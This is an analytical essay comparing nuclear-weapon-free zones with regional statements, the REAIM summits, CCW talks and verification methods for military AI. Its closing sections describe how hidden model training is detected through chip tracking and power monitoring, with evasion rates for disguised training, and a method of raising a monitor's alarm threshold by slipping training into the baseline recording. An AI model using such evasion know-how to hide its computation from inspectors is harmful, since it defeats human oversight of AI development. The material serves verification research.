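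These departures show that the same governments were willing to leave international bodies they disliked. They left bodies that could cause them trouble, since the court can prosecute a president and a regional bloc can impose sanctions after a coup. A zone treaty poses no such threat to a government that does not want a bomb, so leaving would only arouse suspicion.

### Agencies and great powers

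A zone can last without a standing agency. The Central Asian zone has relied on yearly meetings since 2009, and the older South Pacific and Southeast Asian zones use the staff of regional organisations. Africa's commission had no secretariat for the treaty's first six years. An agency may make a zone more useful without being the reason its members stay.

Some statistical evidence suggests that the zones influence what their members say. *Regional socialization and disarmament preferences*, a 2024 article, examined statements at the 2022 and 2023 meetings of the global Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. A program placed speakers on a single scale based on which words they used more or less often than others did. Speakers at one end treated nuclear weapons mainly as a humanitarian wrong, and those at the other mainly as a security problem. The article then tested whether zone membership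 predicted a state's place on the scale in 2022, controlling for its voting agreement with the United States, military spending, economic size, internal conflicts and level of democracy.

Zone members spoke in more humanitarian terms than other states. When the zones were analyzed separately, the effect appeared clearly in Latin America and less strongly in Africa, the two regions with their own treaty agencies. According to the article, this supports the idea that institutions shape their members' views.

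That reading is doubtful for Africa, where many governments barely know what AFCONE, the zone's commission, does. The article mentions another possible explanation, that colonial rule and nuclear testing in Africa shaped how governments there see the subject. Central Asia showed a slight effect in the opposite direction, but that result reflects only Kazakhstan, the one member of the zone that spoke. The data also include only states that chose to attend meetings of a treaty that the nuclear powers oppose. Above all, a speech in New York is not evidence of what a government would do if a neighbour began to enrich uranium.

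Southeast Asia's zone has lasted without a ratified promise from any nuclear power, so a zone can survive without one. Mendenhall finds that the nuclear powers' support has weakened as zones have spread and come closer to places of strategic interest. After ratifying Tlatelolco's protocols, the United States worried that joining those of other zones would set a precedent and limit its ability to defend its allies. Its refusal to ratify the Pacific protocols and its long delay over the African ones have not led any member to reconsider its membership.

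However, a nuclear power can tolerate a zone without ratifying its protocol. No region has established a zone while a nuclear power was determined to keep weapons on land there. The Southeast Asian treaty came after the Americans had left the Philippines, and the Central Asian one after Russia had taken back the Soviet warheads. The nuclear powers could accept or ignore the zones without losing much, because all five treaties left their ships and aircraft free to pass through.

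### Low costs and modest benefits

For most governments, membership adds only some reports and meetings, because they had already accepted IAEA safeguards under the NPT. Officials told Samuel and colleagues that Latin American states also save money and attention because they do not have to plan for a nuclear-armed neighbour. This benefit is hard to measure, since nobody knows how many states would have faced one without the zone.

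Supporters also say a zone helps its members develop peaceful nuclear technology. Dean and colleagues list this among the zones' main purposes, and the African treaty links giving up nuclear weapons to a claim on nuclear science for development. According to Samuel and colleagues, officials in Latin America said being bound by both Tlatelolco and the NPT had made the region's nuclear programmes easier to defend abroad, because other governments had less reason to suspect them.

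Argentina and Brazil offer some support for this. The United States signed a new nuclear cooperation agreement with Argentina in 1996 and one with Brazil in 1997, after years of restricting its exports to them. But by then Argentina was also in the NPT, and both countries had accepted full safeguards, which the main supplier countries had made a condition of nuclear exports in 1992. Argentina had also found customers before it joined any of these treaties, selling a research reactor to Algeria in the 1980s and another to Egypt in 1992.

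For most countries, joining a zone adds little to the access to civilian nuclear technology they could get without it. The NPT already recognises a right to peaceful nuclear energy, and the IAEA gives technical help to its members whether or not they belong to a zone. Russia is building four power reactors in Egypt, which has never ratified the Treaty of Pelindaba. The United Arab Emirates built four without any zone to join. The South Pacific zone has lasted forty years even though no Pacific island state has a nuclear industry to promote.

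Diplomatic weight is a more convincing benefit, at least for small states. A Caribbean government has almost no influence on nuclear policy alone, but Latin America and the Caribbean issue joint declarations as a group of 33. Officials told Samuel and colleagues that anyone with a serious disarmament proposal now has to consider the group's views. López Lechuga, in *The proliferation we need*, wants all 115 signatories to form a similar political coalition. As a Mexican diplomat who used to work for OPANAL, he has an interest in this argument. Statements at the ban treaty meetings only partly support it. Latin American states' positions were close together in 2022 but further apart by 2023, with Brazil and Mexico closer to the security end than most of their neighbours.

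The light burden of membership explains why states stay in a zone better than it explains why anyone made the effort to found one. A treaty that burdens no one attracts no opponents, but it may also have few defenders if a government one day finds it inconvenient. Dean and colleagues report that awareness of the zones' benefits has declined, and people in Central Asia told Samuel and colleagues that the public knows less about the zone now than it did about the idea in the 1990s.

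### Central Europe, 1957 to 1962

Comparing only the five successful zones would be biased, because a condition present in all five might also have been present where zones failed.

Adam Rapacki, the Polish foreign minister, first raised his plan for Central Europe at the UN in October 1957 and set it out in a formal memorandum the following February. Ali (2023), in *Book Review of Nuclear Weapons Free Zones*, calls it the first proposal for a zone, though a Soviet proposal came a year earlier. Rapacki's plan already had most of the parts of a modern zone. Poland, Czechoslovakia and the two German states would have neither made nor hosted nuclear weapons, the nuclear powers would have promised not to use them against the area, and inspectors on the ground and in the air would have checked compliance.

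The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's *Nuclear-weapons-free zones* attributes the Rapacki Plan's failure to Cold War tension. NATO governments relied on American nuclear weapons to offset the larger Soviet army, and in December 1957 they agreed to build up stocks of warheads in Europe. The plan would have removed those weapons from West Germany and left the Soviet army where it was. The West German government also feared that signing a treaty alongside East Germany would amount to recognising it. Rapacki offered a revised version with cuts in conventional forces, but the Western governments rejected that too, and a final version in 1962 also failed.

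A small part of the plan did come about after the Cold War. The 1990 treaty that settled the terms of German unification bars foreign nuclear weapons from the former East Germany. By then the Soviet Union had agreed to withdraw its forces, so neither side had to give up anything it still wanted to keep there.

### Korea, 1992

The Korean case is especially useful because the two governments reached an agreement that then collapsed. North and South Korea signed a joint declaration on denuclearisation in January 1992, a few weeks after South Korea announced that no American nuclear weapons remained on its territory. They promised not to test, make, receive, possess, store, deploy or use nuclear weapons. They also promised not to have enrichment or reprocessing plants, a commitment no zone treaty requires. A joint commission was to arrange inspections of sites that one side chose and the other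 agreed to.

The commission never agreed on the rules for a single inspection. South Korea wanted to inspect suspicious sites at short notice, but North Korea refused such inspections on its own territory and wanted access to American bases. In 1992 IAEA inspectors found signs that the North had separated more plutonium than it had declared. North Korea announced in March 1993 that it would leave the NPT, suspended the decision that June, and withdrew in 2003. It tested a bomb in 2006 and has since pronounced the joint declaration void.

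Argentina and Brazil had signed their safeguards agreement with the IAEA and ABACC only five weeks before the Korean declaration. Both arrangements provided for mutual inspection and a joint body between two rivals, and the Korean text was stricter. But Argentina and Brazil had already settled their main dispute, and their presidents had visited each other's secret plants. The two Koreas had no peace treaty, and the North was apparently hiding plutonium when it signed, which a stricter text could not make up for.

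### The Middle East since 1974

Iran and Egypt proposed a Middle Eastern zone in 1974, and in 1990 Egypt widened it to include chemical and biological weapons. In 1995, NPT members adopted a resolution supporting the proposal as part of the package that extended the treaty indefinitely. A conference planned for 2012 never met. In 2018, the UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to convene one every year until the region agreed on a treaty.

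The conference first met in November 2019. The United States stayed away, as did Israel, the only country in the region with nuclear weapons, which it does not acknowledge having. Egypt told the United Nations that the first five sessions adopted reports with important elements on what a treaty might cover and require. The delegates have therefore made progress on drafting without Israel.

The main dispute is over sequence. Israel has long said that peace and mutual recognition must come before a zone. Arab governments reply that a region cannot be secure while one state keeps nuclear weapons outside inspection. The other states could copy the waiver in the Latin American treaty and start without Israel, but that would mean formally accepting the imbalance they object to.

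Talks on a Middle East zone went on even though Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and the conflict with Iran continued into 2026. *Oman pushes for Middle East free of nuclear weapons* (Tridwip, 2026) reports that a working committee chaired by Oman met in September to examine how a treaty might be structured and enforced. The conference's seventh session opened in New York in November, according to *Oman chairs conference on ME zone free of WMD* (Oman Observer, 2026).

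Statements around the session suggest that positions have changed little. Al-Anba's *الكويت ضرورة إنشاء منطقة خالية من الأسلحة النووية والدمار الشامل* (2026) reports that Kuwait insists on inspection of all Israeli nuclear installations. The United Arab Emirates asked more gently for progress that respects the region's legitimate security concerns, according to Al-Ittihad's *الإمارات تجدد التزامها بإنشاء منطقة خالية من الأسلحة النووية* (2026). It is unclear what, if anything, the session agreed.

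*Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Trends in the Middle East* (Leung 2026), a report for the UN's disarmament research institute, calls the zone the only comprehensive multilateral effort to deal with the region's weapons of mass destruction. That is a reason to keep the talks going, but it does not make a treaty more likely. Iran can now argue that being a non-nuclear member of the NPT did not protect it from attack, and Israel can argue that NPT membership did not stop Iran from enriching uranium close to weapons grade.

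### The conditions side by side

Lacovsky's book is the fullest attempt to explain why some regions form zones and others do not. He tested four conditions: a shared interest in avoiding nuclear threats; liberal conditions such as democracy, regional institutions and economic cooperation; leadership by regional powers; and a commitment to non-proliferation norms. According to Ali's review, the South Pacific fully met all four. Democracy proved irrelevant in Africa and Central Asia, and regional cooperation was weak in Central Asia, but the three conditions other than the liberal one held in every zone. The Middle East met none of the four.

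This result can't show which of the four conditions matters if the only failure lacks all of them. The conditions are also loose enough to fit most cases. Lacovsky counts regional leadership as confirmed in Africa, though he finds it difficult to decide which country led. He counts Argentina and Brazil among Latin America's leaders, although Tlatelolco did not bind either until 1994. He also asks how zones begin, and the reasons they last may be different.

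The next table shows how the six explanations in this section apply to the five zones and three failures. The first column combines selection with the low burden of joining, because joining is easy for a government that has nothing to give up.

| Region | Weapons or programme still to give up | NPT already bound the members | Political change beforehand | Standing body of its own | Nuclear powers with a ratified promise | Nuclear power plants | Outcome |
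|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latin America and the Caribbean | None | Not the founders or the four late joiners | In Argentina, Brazil and Chile | Yes | Five | Three countries | In force since 1969 |
| South Pacific | None | Nearly all | In Australia and New Zealand | No | Four | None | In force since 1986 |
| Southeast Asia | None | Yes | In the Philippines | No | None | None | In force since 1997 |
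| Africa | None | Nearly all | In South Africa | Yes, but weak | Four | South Africa | In force since 2009 |
| Central Asia | None | Yes | Independence | No | Four | None | In force since 2009 |
| Central Europe | American weapons in West Germany | NPT did not exist | No | No | None | None | Never agreed |
| Korea | North Korean programme | Yes | No | A joint commission | None | South Korea | Agreed in 1992, then collapsed |
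| Middle East | Israeli weapons | All but Israel | No change that ended the rivalry | No | None | Iran and the Emirates | Under discussion since 1974 |

Only the first column separates all the successes from all the failures. The zones that lasted differ in their standing bodies, ratified promises and nuclear industries, so none of these is necessary. The Korean agreement failed despite NPT membership. Political change nearly separates the two groups, but the founders of Tlatelolco succeeded without it, and it seems to work by removing what the first column lists, as it did in South Africa.

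This is somewhat circular, since a region that still has a bomb cannot by definition be free of nuclear weapons. The finding is still useful because it shows that governments have to give up any nuclear weapons they have before a zone can cover them, and no zone treaty has ever made a government give up a weapon it wanted to keep.

Eight cases cannot support a much stronger conclusion than that. Six yes-or-no conditions can combine in 64 ways, so most combinations have never occurred. The cases are also not independent, because later negotiators copied Tlatelolco and learned from its mistakes. All five zones have survived, but we cannot confidently rule out that each had a 45 per cent chance of collapsing by now, because even at that risk all five would survive about one time in twenty. Their survival also leaves no failed zone treaty to compare them with. The closest case is the Korean declaration,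 which had only two members.

The most informative case would be a member whose government came to want a bomb after joining. Brazil has given only a faint hint of one. In 2019 Eduardo Bolsonaro, the president's son and chairman of the lower house's foreign affairs committee, said that other countries would take Brazil more seriously if it had nuclear weapons. His father's government did not pursue the idea. But a Brazilian president who wanted a bomb would have to break or leave the NPT, Tlatelolco and the agreement with Argentina, and get around a constitution that allows only peaceful nuclear activity. If that president held back, it would be hard to tell which of these barriers was responsible.

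## What regions have agreed on military AI so far

No region has a treaty on military AI. Governments in Latin America, the Caribbean and West Africa have issued joint statements asking for a global treaty on autonomous weapons, and Southeast Asia's defence ministers have issued a joint statement on AI cooperation. None of these statements is legally binding, and the governments do not promise to keep any weapon out of their own region, which is the first thing members of a nuclear-weapon-free zone promise one another.

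### Three uses of AI in war

Once activated, an autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human action. A drone might fly to a stretch of front line, compare its camera images with stored pictures of tanks, and dive at the first match. Blanchard, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, explains in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* why armed forces want such weapons. A drone without an operator doesn't need a constant radio link, so it can keep working where the signal fails. It may also make up for a shortage of soldiers, and if it is cheap, an army can afford to lose it. Blanchard doubts that the technology alone will be able to tell civilians from soldiers.

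A targeting aid sorts intelligence and suggests what to attack, and a person approves the strike. Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* cites press reports that American forces used Claude, Anthropic's language model, in operations in Iran in 2026. Claude ran inside Maven, a military decision-making platform, and reportedly helped to assess intelligence, plan strikes and work through possible battlefield situations.

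In nuclear command, AI could help officers judge whether a warning of incoming missiles is real, or draw up options for a president. In the extreme case, a government could let software order a launch.

States treat these uses differently because their interests differ in each case. Many countries could buy or build a simple autonomous weapon, and campaigners can say exactly what they want to forbid, which is letting a machine decide to attack. Targeting aids leave that decision to a person, at least formally, and many armed forces want them, so governments mostly discuss good practice for these systems instead of bans. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, so a rule on AI in launch decisions would not require the others to give up anything, and the nine have reasons to fear a war started by a software error.

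Autonomous weapons and targeting aids differ little in practice, because an officer who approves hundreds of suggested targets, spending a few seconds on each, is hardly choosing them.

### Latin America and the Caribbean

On 24 February 2023, at a conference in Costa Rica, governments from Latin America and the Caribbean agreed to the Belén Communiqué. Stop Killer Robots' *Significant act of political leadership* puts the number of states at 33, which is also the number of parties to the Treaty of Tlatelolco. Just Security's *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations*, by two members of Human Rights Watch, gives "over 30". Russia and the United States were among thirteen observers.

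The governments committed to promoting "the urgent negotiation of an international legally binding instrument" that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. They called it "paramount to maintain meaningful human control". Meaningful human control has no agreed definition, but it roughly means that a person understands what a weapon will do and can decide whether to let it. The governments did not choose a place for the negotiations. Other bodies in the Americas took up the subject in the same year. ICRC's *Regulating autonomous weapons* lists a resolution of the Organization of American States' General Assembly and texts from two Central American institutions.

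The Caribbean Community (CARICOM) issued its own declaration in Port of Spain on 6 September 2023. Its members went further than the Belén governments by specifying what a treaty should ban. According to Stop Killer Robots' *Historic Declaration Adopted at CARICOM Conference*, they want to prohibit unpredictable or uncontrollable autonomous weapons that can use force without meaningful human control, as well as autonomous weapons designed or used to apply force against people. They would regulate all other autonomous weapons. Under this approach, a system that shoots down incoming missiles could remain lawful under conditions, but a drone that uses face recognition to attack people would be banned.

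CARICOM also stresses the danger that gangs and terrorists will get hold of these weapons, and that the weapons will be used in policing and at borders. These dangers get less attention in Geneva, where diplomats mostly discuss war. They help to explain why CARICOM's members asked for a global treaty. A Caribbean government can largely keep out another country's missiles by refusing to host them, but it cannot stop smugglers so easily, so it would benefit from rules in the countries where the weapons are made.

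### West Africa and the African Union

Representatives of the member states of ECOWAS, the West African bloc, met in Freetown, Sierra Leone, in April 2024. Their *Communiqué of the Regional Conference on the Peace and Security Aspects* (2024) commits the states to support urgent negotiation of a binding treaty, work towards common regional positions, talk to outside organisations and experts, and carry out together the common position that emerges.

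The text does not define autonomous weapons or assign a task to any institution. In its most distinctive passage, the representatives expressed fear that these weapons would become easy to copy and trade, and would reach criminal networks and armed groups in a region where arms traffic is already poorly regulated. They also cited the Belén and CARICOM texts, so the regions are borrowing from one another, as the drafters of the nuclear zones did.

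Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger have since left ECOWAS, and the Freetown commitments probably no longer mean anything to them. A bloc's political position does not apply to a government that leaves, but the Treaty of Pelindaba still binds Mali and Burkina Faso because they joined it as individual states.

The African Union has moved more slowly. According to the Freetown communiqué, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights drew attention to the need for meaningful human control in 2021, and African states called for a binding treaty at the UN that year. In 2025 the Union's Peace and Security Council pressed for a common African position on AI and security. As of early December 2026, it is unclear whether the Union has adopted one.

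### Southeast Asia

ASEAN's defence ministers issued a joint statement in February 2025 on cooperation over AI in the defence sector. It covers military AI in general, whereas the other regional texts deal only with autonomous weapons. However, it is much less demanding than those texts and does not call for a treaty or a ban.

ASEAN works by consensus, so the statement had to suit both the Philippines, which supports a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, and Singapore, which has the region's most advanced armed forces. ASEAN members also agreed on a strong nuclear treaty by consensus in 1995, but none of them had or wanted nuclear weapons then, whereas some would have to give something up in a strong agreement on military AI.

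### What the governments have offered

The Tlatelolco negotiators finished their text about four years after the five Latin American presidents' 1963 declaration. About as much time has passed since the Belén Communiqué, and no regional treaty on autonomous weapons is in sight. The main reason is that the presidents spoke of what their own countries would renounce, whereas the Belén governments asked for a negotiation among all countries and could each still buy an autonomous drone without breaking their word.

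The Just Security article names ten countries that are investing heavily in such weapons: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, India, Israel, Iran, Turkey, South Korea and Australia. None is in Latin America, the Caribbean or West Africa. As with the nuclear zones, the states most willing to support a ban have little to give up. But the comparison makes the AI texts look slightly stronger than they are, because a small state that changes its mind can get a drone far more easily than a nuclear bomb.

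People who want stricter rules disagree about whether non-binding texts help. Two writers from Human Rights Watch argue that voluntary measures let governments appear active while automated killing spreads. Blanchard reports that some policymakers see political declarations as a way to build shared understanding and prepare for law. The history of the nuclear zones somewhat supports this gradual approach, since the Latin American, African and Southeast Asian treaties all began with political declarations. But Africa and Southeast Asia then took more than two decades to agree on treaties, and military AI is changing much faster than nuclear weapons did.

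### What UNIDIR heard in five regions

UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, has the broadest account of what governments think. Afina's *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* summarises five consultations held in 2025: in Seoul for Asia and the Pacific, Geneva for Europe and North America, Islamabad for West Asia and the Middle East, Nairobi for Africa, and New York for Latin America and the Caribbean. Spain, South Korea and the Netherlands convened them to prepare for a summit on military AI.

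Government officials discussed their policies in plenary sessions and small groups, and companies, academics and campaigners took part in other sessions. Each meeting also included a tabletop exercise with a fictional crisis. Participants had to say what assurances they would want before buying three kinds of AI system: electronic warfare tools, swarms of uncrewed vehicles for surveillance, and software that supports commanders' decisions.

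Afina found no single approach to governing military AI, because regions differ in their security problems, legal traditions and technical capacity. Participants at the Latin American meeting broadened the discussion to include policing, borders and organised crime, which also shaped the CARICOM declaration. But participants in all regions worried about armed groups acquiring AI weapons and about escalation, including between nuclear-armed states. They also agreed on the need to comply with international law and to turn general principles into working procedures.

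Many states preferred to negotiate at the UN rather than through outside initiatives. Participants also recognised that companies have a decisive role, since they design the systems, choose the data and maintain the software after delivery. The treaties for nuclear-weapon-free zones, by contrast, deal almost entirely with what governments do.

The report is a summary by one author who attended all five meetings, so a reader cannot tell from a phrase like "participants across regions" how many governments held a view. South Korea and Spain, which paid for the study, also helped run the summits it discusses. The report's account of shared worries is probably reliable, because they came up in such different places, but it is weak evidence of what any government would sign.

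### The summit in Spain

The summit, held in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026, was the third in the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) series. The series covers all military AI, including targeting aids, and produces voluntary texts. According to the Just Security article, 57 countries, including China, endorsed the text from the first summit, held in The Hague in 2023. More than 60 signed the second text in Seoul in 2024, including the United States but not China. Hiebert reports that only 35 of the 85 participating countries signed the third, *Pathways to Action*. China, Israel, Russia and the United States declined.

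Some governments may have balked at the new text because it was meant to put the earlier principles into practice and so demanded more of them. American policy had also changed. A month before the summit, the Pentagon adopted an AI strategy that calls for "aggressively identifying and eliminating bureaucratic barriers" to the use of AI and sets out plans to use AI agents for everything from campaign planning to carrying out attacks.

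The major powers refused to sign even though signing carried no risk of a court case or an inspection, which weakens the hope that avoiding legal commitments will bring them in. Hiebert still wants the middle powers that did sign to keep working on a code of conduct, so that one is ready if the larger powers later want it. Supporters of the African and Southeast Asian nuclear-weapon-free zones did much the same while they waited for conditions to change.

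### Two more years in Geneva

The main negotiations on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Each of its five protocols covers one category of weapon, such as blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal that all the others support.

In 2023, the states parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) told a group of government experts to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). The group adopted its elements by consensus on 4 September 2026. They define a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and "technological components operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life,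 without intervention by a human operator (EJIL: Talk!, *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2026).

Earlier drafts required the components to be functionally integrated, which excluded equipment that merely helps a weapon. For example, a military weather station may send data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it. The final wording is looser, and in a network where any of several sensors might find a target and any of several computers might confirm it, nobody can say in advance which parts make up the weapon. The definition also depends on what a combination of components can do, so equipment might count merely because it could contribute to an attack.

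This matters for companies that sell AI to armed forces. After Anthropic refused to license its models for fully autonomous lethal weapons, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk and made an agreement with OpenAI. According to Hiebert, OpenAI's national security chief argued that the company's models could not become part of weapons because the agreement limits them to the cloud. Under the Geneva definition, a model in the cloud might still be a component of an autonomous weapon if its output led to an attack with no person in between.

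Agreement on the definition raised hopes for a treaty. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating for twenty-five days in 2027 and having a draft protocol that year. Four of the seven belong to nuclear-weapon-free zones. Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian diplomat due to chair the relevant committee, then suggested fifteen days of talks in each of 2027 and 2028, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution that Løvold takes as evidence of broad support for international controls.

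The parties to the CCW met from 16 November and reached a decision early on 21 November. Their experts will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an international instrument, and governments will decide whether it should be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework only after the draft is finished. The conference's president told AFP that some countries objected even to the word "negotiate", and the conference settled on "elaborate" (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, The New Indian Express, 2026).

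According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the United States wanted voluntary norms, and Russia held that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) names Israel as a third opponent of a stronger outcome. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

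The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for the laws of war, regretted the lack of a clear mandate for a treaty. In a paper published that August, the ICRC (2026) wrote that its proposal aims to prevent the use of the most unacceptable autonomous weapons rather than ban all of them, and that clear rules would also spare developers costly redesigns.

The decision is progress for a forum that had argued for over a decade, but the consensus rule will apply again in 2028. Latin American governments avoided this problem in the 1960s by putting the nuclear powers' obligations into separate protocols. States that want a binding treaty on autonomous weapons could also negotiate without the objectors, as governments did with the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Human Rights Watch recommends this, but the countries with the most advanced autonomous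 weapons would probably not join.

### Human control of nuclear launch

Four of the five nuclear-weapon states have said publicly that people must control the use of nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France told the NPT's members in 2022 that they would keep human control over all actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use them. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia joined neither statement.

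The agreement between Biden and Xi would not clearly rule out a launch ordered by a president because an AI system mistook a flock of birds for missiles, since the president would still have made the decision. The 2022 statement comes closer to covering this case because it includes the actions that inform a decision. Neither is a treaty, and a later government could drop either without telling anyone.

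A commission of experts linked to the REAIM summits recommended in September 2025 that no AI program should ever be able to authorise a nuclear strike, Hiebert reports. Later that year, the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution on AI in nuclear command. A ban on AI authorising nuclear strikes may be the easiest rule on military AI for the nuclear powers to accept, since most of them already claim to follow it, but it would be much harder for outsiders to confirm that they do.

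### How close the regional texts come to a zone

None of the regional statements proposes a zone free of autonomous weapons, and it is unclear whether any government has formally proposed one modelled on Tlatelolco or another nuclear zone. The closest idea came from Antigua and Barbuda's ambassador to the United States, in a speech to the CARICOM conference in September 2023. In an article based on the speech, *The Caribbean should ban lethal autonomous weapons* (Caribbean Times), he argued that the region should not wait for the rest of the world.

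The ambassador wanted Caribbean states to pass laws banning the import of autonomous weapons, with heavy fines or long prison terms for possession and trafficking and harsher penalties for use. He stressed that the views were his own. The plan resembles Mongolia's nuclear-weapon-free status more than it resembles a zone, because it relies on national law instead of a regional treaty. But Mongolia also obtained political assurances from the nuclear powers, and the ambassador's plan includes no promises from outside states. He did not mention Tlatelolco, although his country is a party to it. Unlike the CARICOM declaration, his proposal would make the weapons illegal in the Caribbean itself.

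The table compares the regional texts with Tlatelolco. It leaves out the African Union because it is unclear whether the union's members have agreed on a common position.

| Text | Prohibition | Definition | Area | Outside guarantees | Checking | Institution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tlatelolco, 1967 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, OPANAL |
| Belén Communiqué, 2023 | Only a request for a global one | No | No | No | No | No |
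| CARICOM declaration, 2023 | Only a request for a global one | Partial: describes two kinds of weapon to ban | No | No | No | No new body |
| Freetown Communiqué, 2024 | Only a request for a global one | No | No | No | No | No new body |
| ASEAN defence ministers' statement, 2025 | No | Not clear | No | No | No | No new body; the ministers already meet regularly |

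## Checking limits on military AI

Military AI uses no material that inspectors could weigh and account for, as the IAEA does with plutonium. The closest equivalent is the specialised chips that companies need by the thousand to train the largest models. But battlefield weapons can run on small, cheap chips, so checking them would depend mostly on records of each attack and on what investigators find afterwards.

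### Why software cannot replace uranium

Copying software, unlike stealing plutonium, leaves nothing missing from an inventory, and much software has civilian as well as military uses. A weapon that waits for a person's approval may differ from one that doesn't by only a few lines of code. *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) points out that even if an army let inspectors read a drone's entire control program and they found nothing wrong, it could upload a version that attacks autonomously as soon as they left. *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025) adds that autonomy may be just a setting on a remotely operated weapon. Russia's V2U drone, for example, can identify and select targets itself or be flown by an operator using video, according to C-UAS Hub.

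Limits on training large models and limits on battlefield weapons need different kinds of checking. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers only computing that uses thousands of high-end chips for months, and it acknowledges that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military uses. RBC-Ukraine reports that around 20 Ukrainian brigades use a $50 to $100 AI targeting module for drones.

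*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) offers the opposite hypothesis, that computing power tracks risk more closely in military AI than in AI generally. If so, limiting computing power could limit the danger. The hypothesis may be true of systems that plan whole campaigns, but the cheap drone modules are strong evidence against it for weapons.

### Finding the chips

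In 2023 Mauricio Baker compared AI treaties with nuclear arms control and concluded that, with enough preparation, checking limits on large-scale AI need not be harder than the inspections already done for nuclear weapons. Much of the preparation he wanted was technical, and researchers have since begun to test parts of it.

An inspector would start by locating the AI chips. The supply chain makes this easier because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the most advanced processors, and only three firms make the memory they need. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think many of the rest are traceable too, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

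Smaller hidden data centres are harder to find. One with about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws roughly 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that looks unusual on a building that size. With 1,000 chips, the cooling units look like those on a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. In one test of satellite detection, a classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that level. A government trying to hide its chips might conceal even 10,000 to 100,000 of them.

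*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) recommends tracking chips rather than searching for data centres. Smuggling is an obvious problem for this approach. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes vendors in Shenzhen openly selling H100s, which American rules bar from export to China.

One way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a signal from a trusted server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes less than 10 milliseconds, the chip must be less than 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply but cannot make it arrive sooner. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that developers have demonstrated this method on H100s.

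### Finding out what the chips are doing

Even if inspectors know where every chip is, they must still find out what it is computing. Baker and colleagues propose six independent sources of evidence: security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They expect that cheats could get round the technical methods until engineers make substantial progress, but whistleblower programmes and interviews need little new technology.

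Most of the recent tests try to distinguish training a model from running a finished one. During training, a chip repeatedly updates the model's internal values, and each update shows up in the chip's power use.

*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) uses a probe clamped around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip to record 17 AI models and 25 other workloads. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses readings that chips already produce about themselves. Collecting these readings adds no overhead, but the operator's own software supplies them and could fake them. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) records the permitted work on one chip and flags anything that looks different. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and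 Graham, 2026) simulates a single meter outside a whole data centre.

| Test | Source of readings | Undisguised training | Disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Probe on one chip | 97% accuracy in telling training from other work | 48–88% detected for the hardest disguise; at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Rahman and Tajdari | The chips' own sensors | 98% accuracy | 43% for the hardest disguise |
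| Kimpson | Probe on one chip, compared with permitted work | At least 99.9% of samples flagged | All 188 hidden episodes detected, typically within 3 seconds |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated data centre meter | At least 96% detected | Up to 73% of five-minute samples missed, but at least 87% of runs caught over a day |

These are good results for such a young field, but they come from single chips and simulations, and a determined government would try more disguises than a few researchers can. Disguise also takes more computing. In small-scale tests, the method that best fooled the simulated meter took 93 to 267 per cent more to train an equally good model.

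Kimpson also found a way to defeat his own method. He set the alarm threshold from a recording of permitted work, so that 5 per cent of the samples would exceed it. If an operator secretly trains a model while inspectors are making that recording, the threshold rises. Adding 18 samples of training to 340 samples of permitted work was enough to hide training that ran alongside permitted work, and the monitor showed no sign of a problem.

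The nearest equivalent to a nuclear material balance is an energy account:

energy used = declared operations × energy for each + hidden operations × energy for each + overhead

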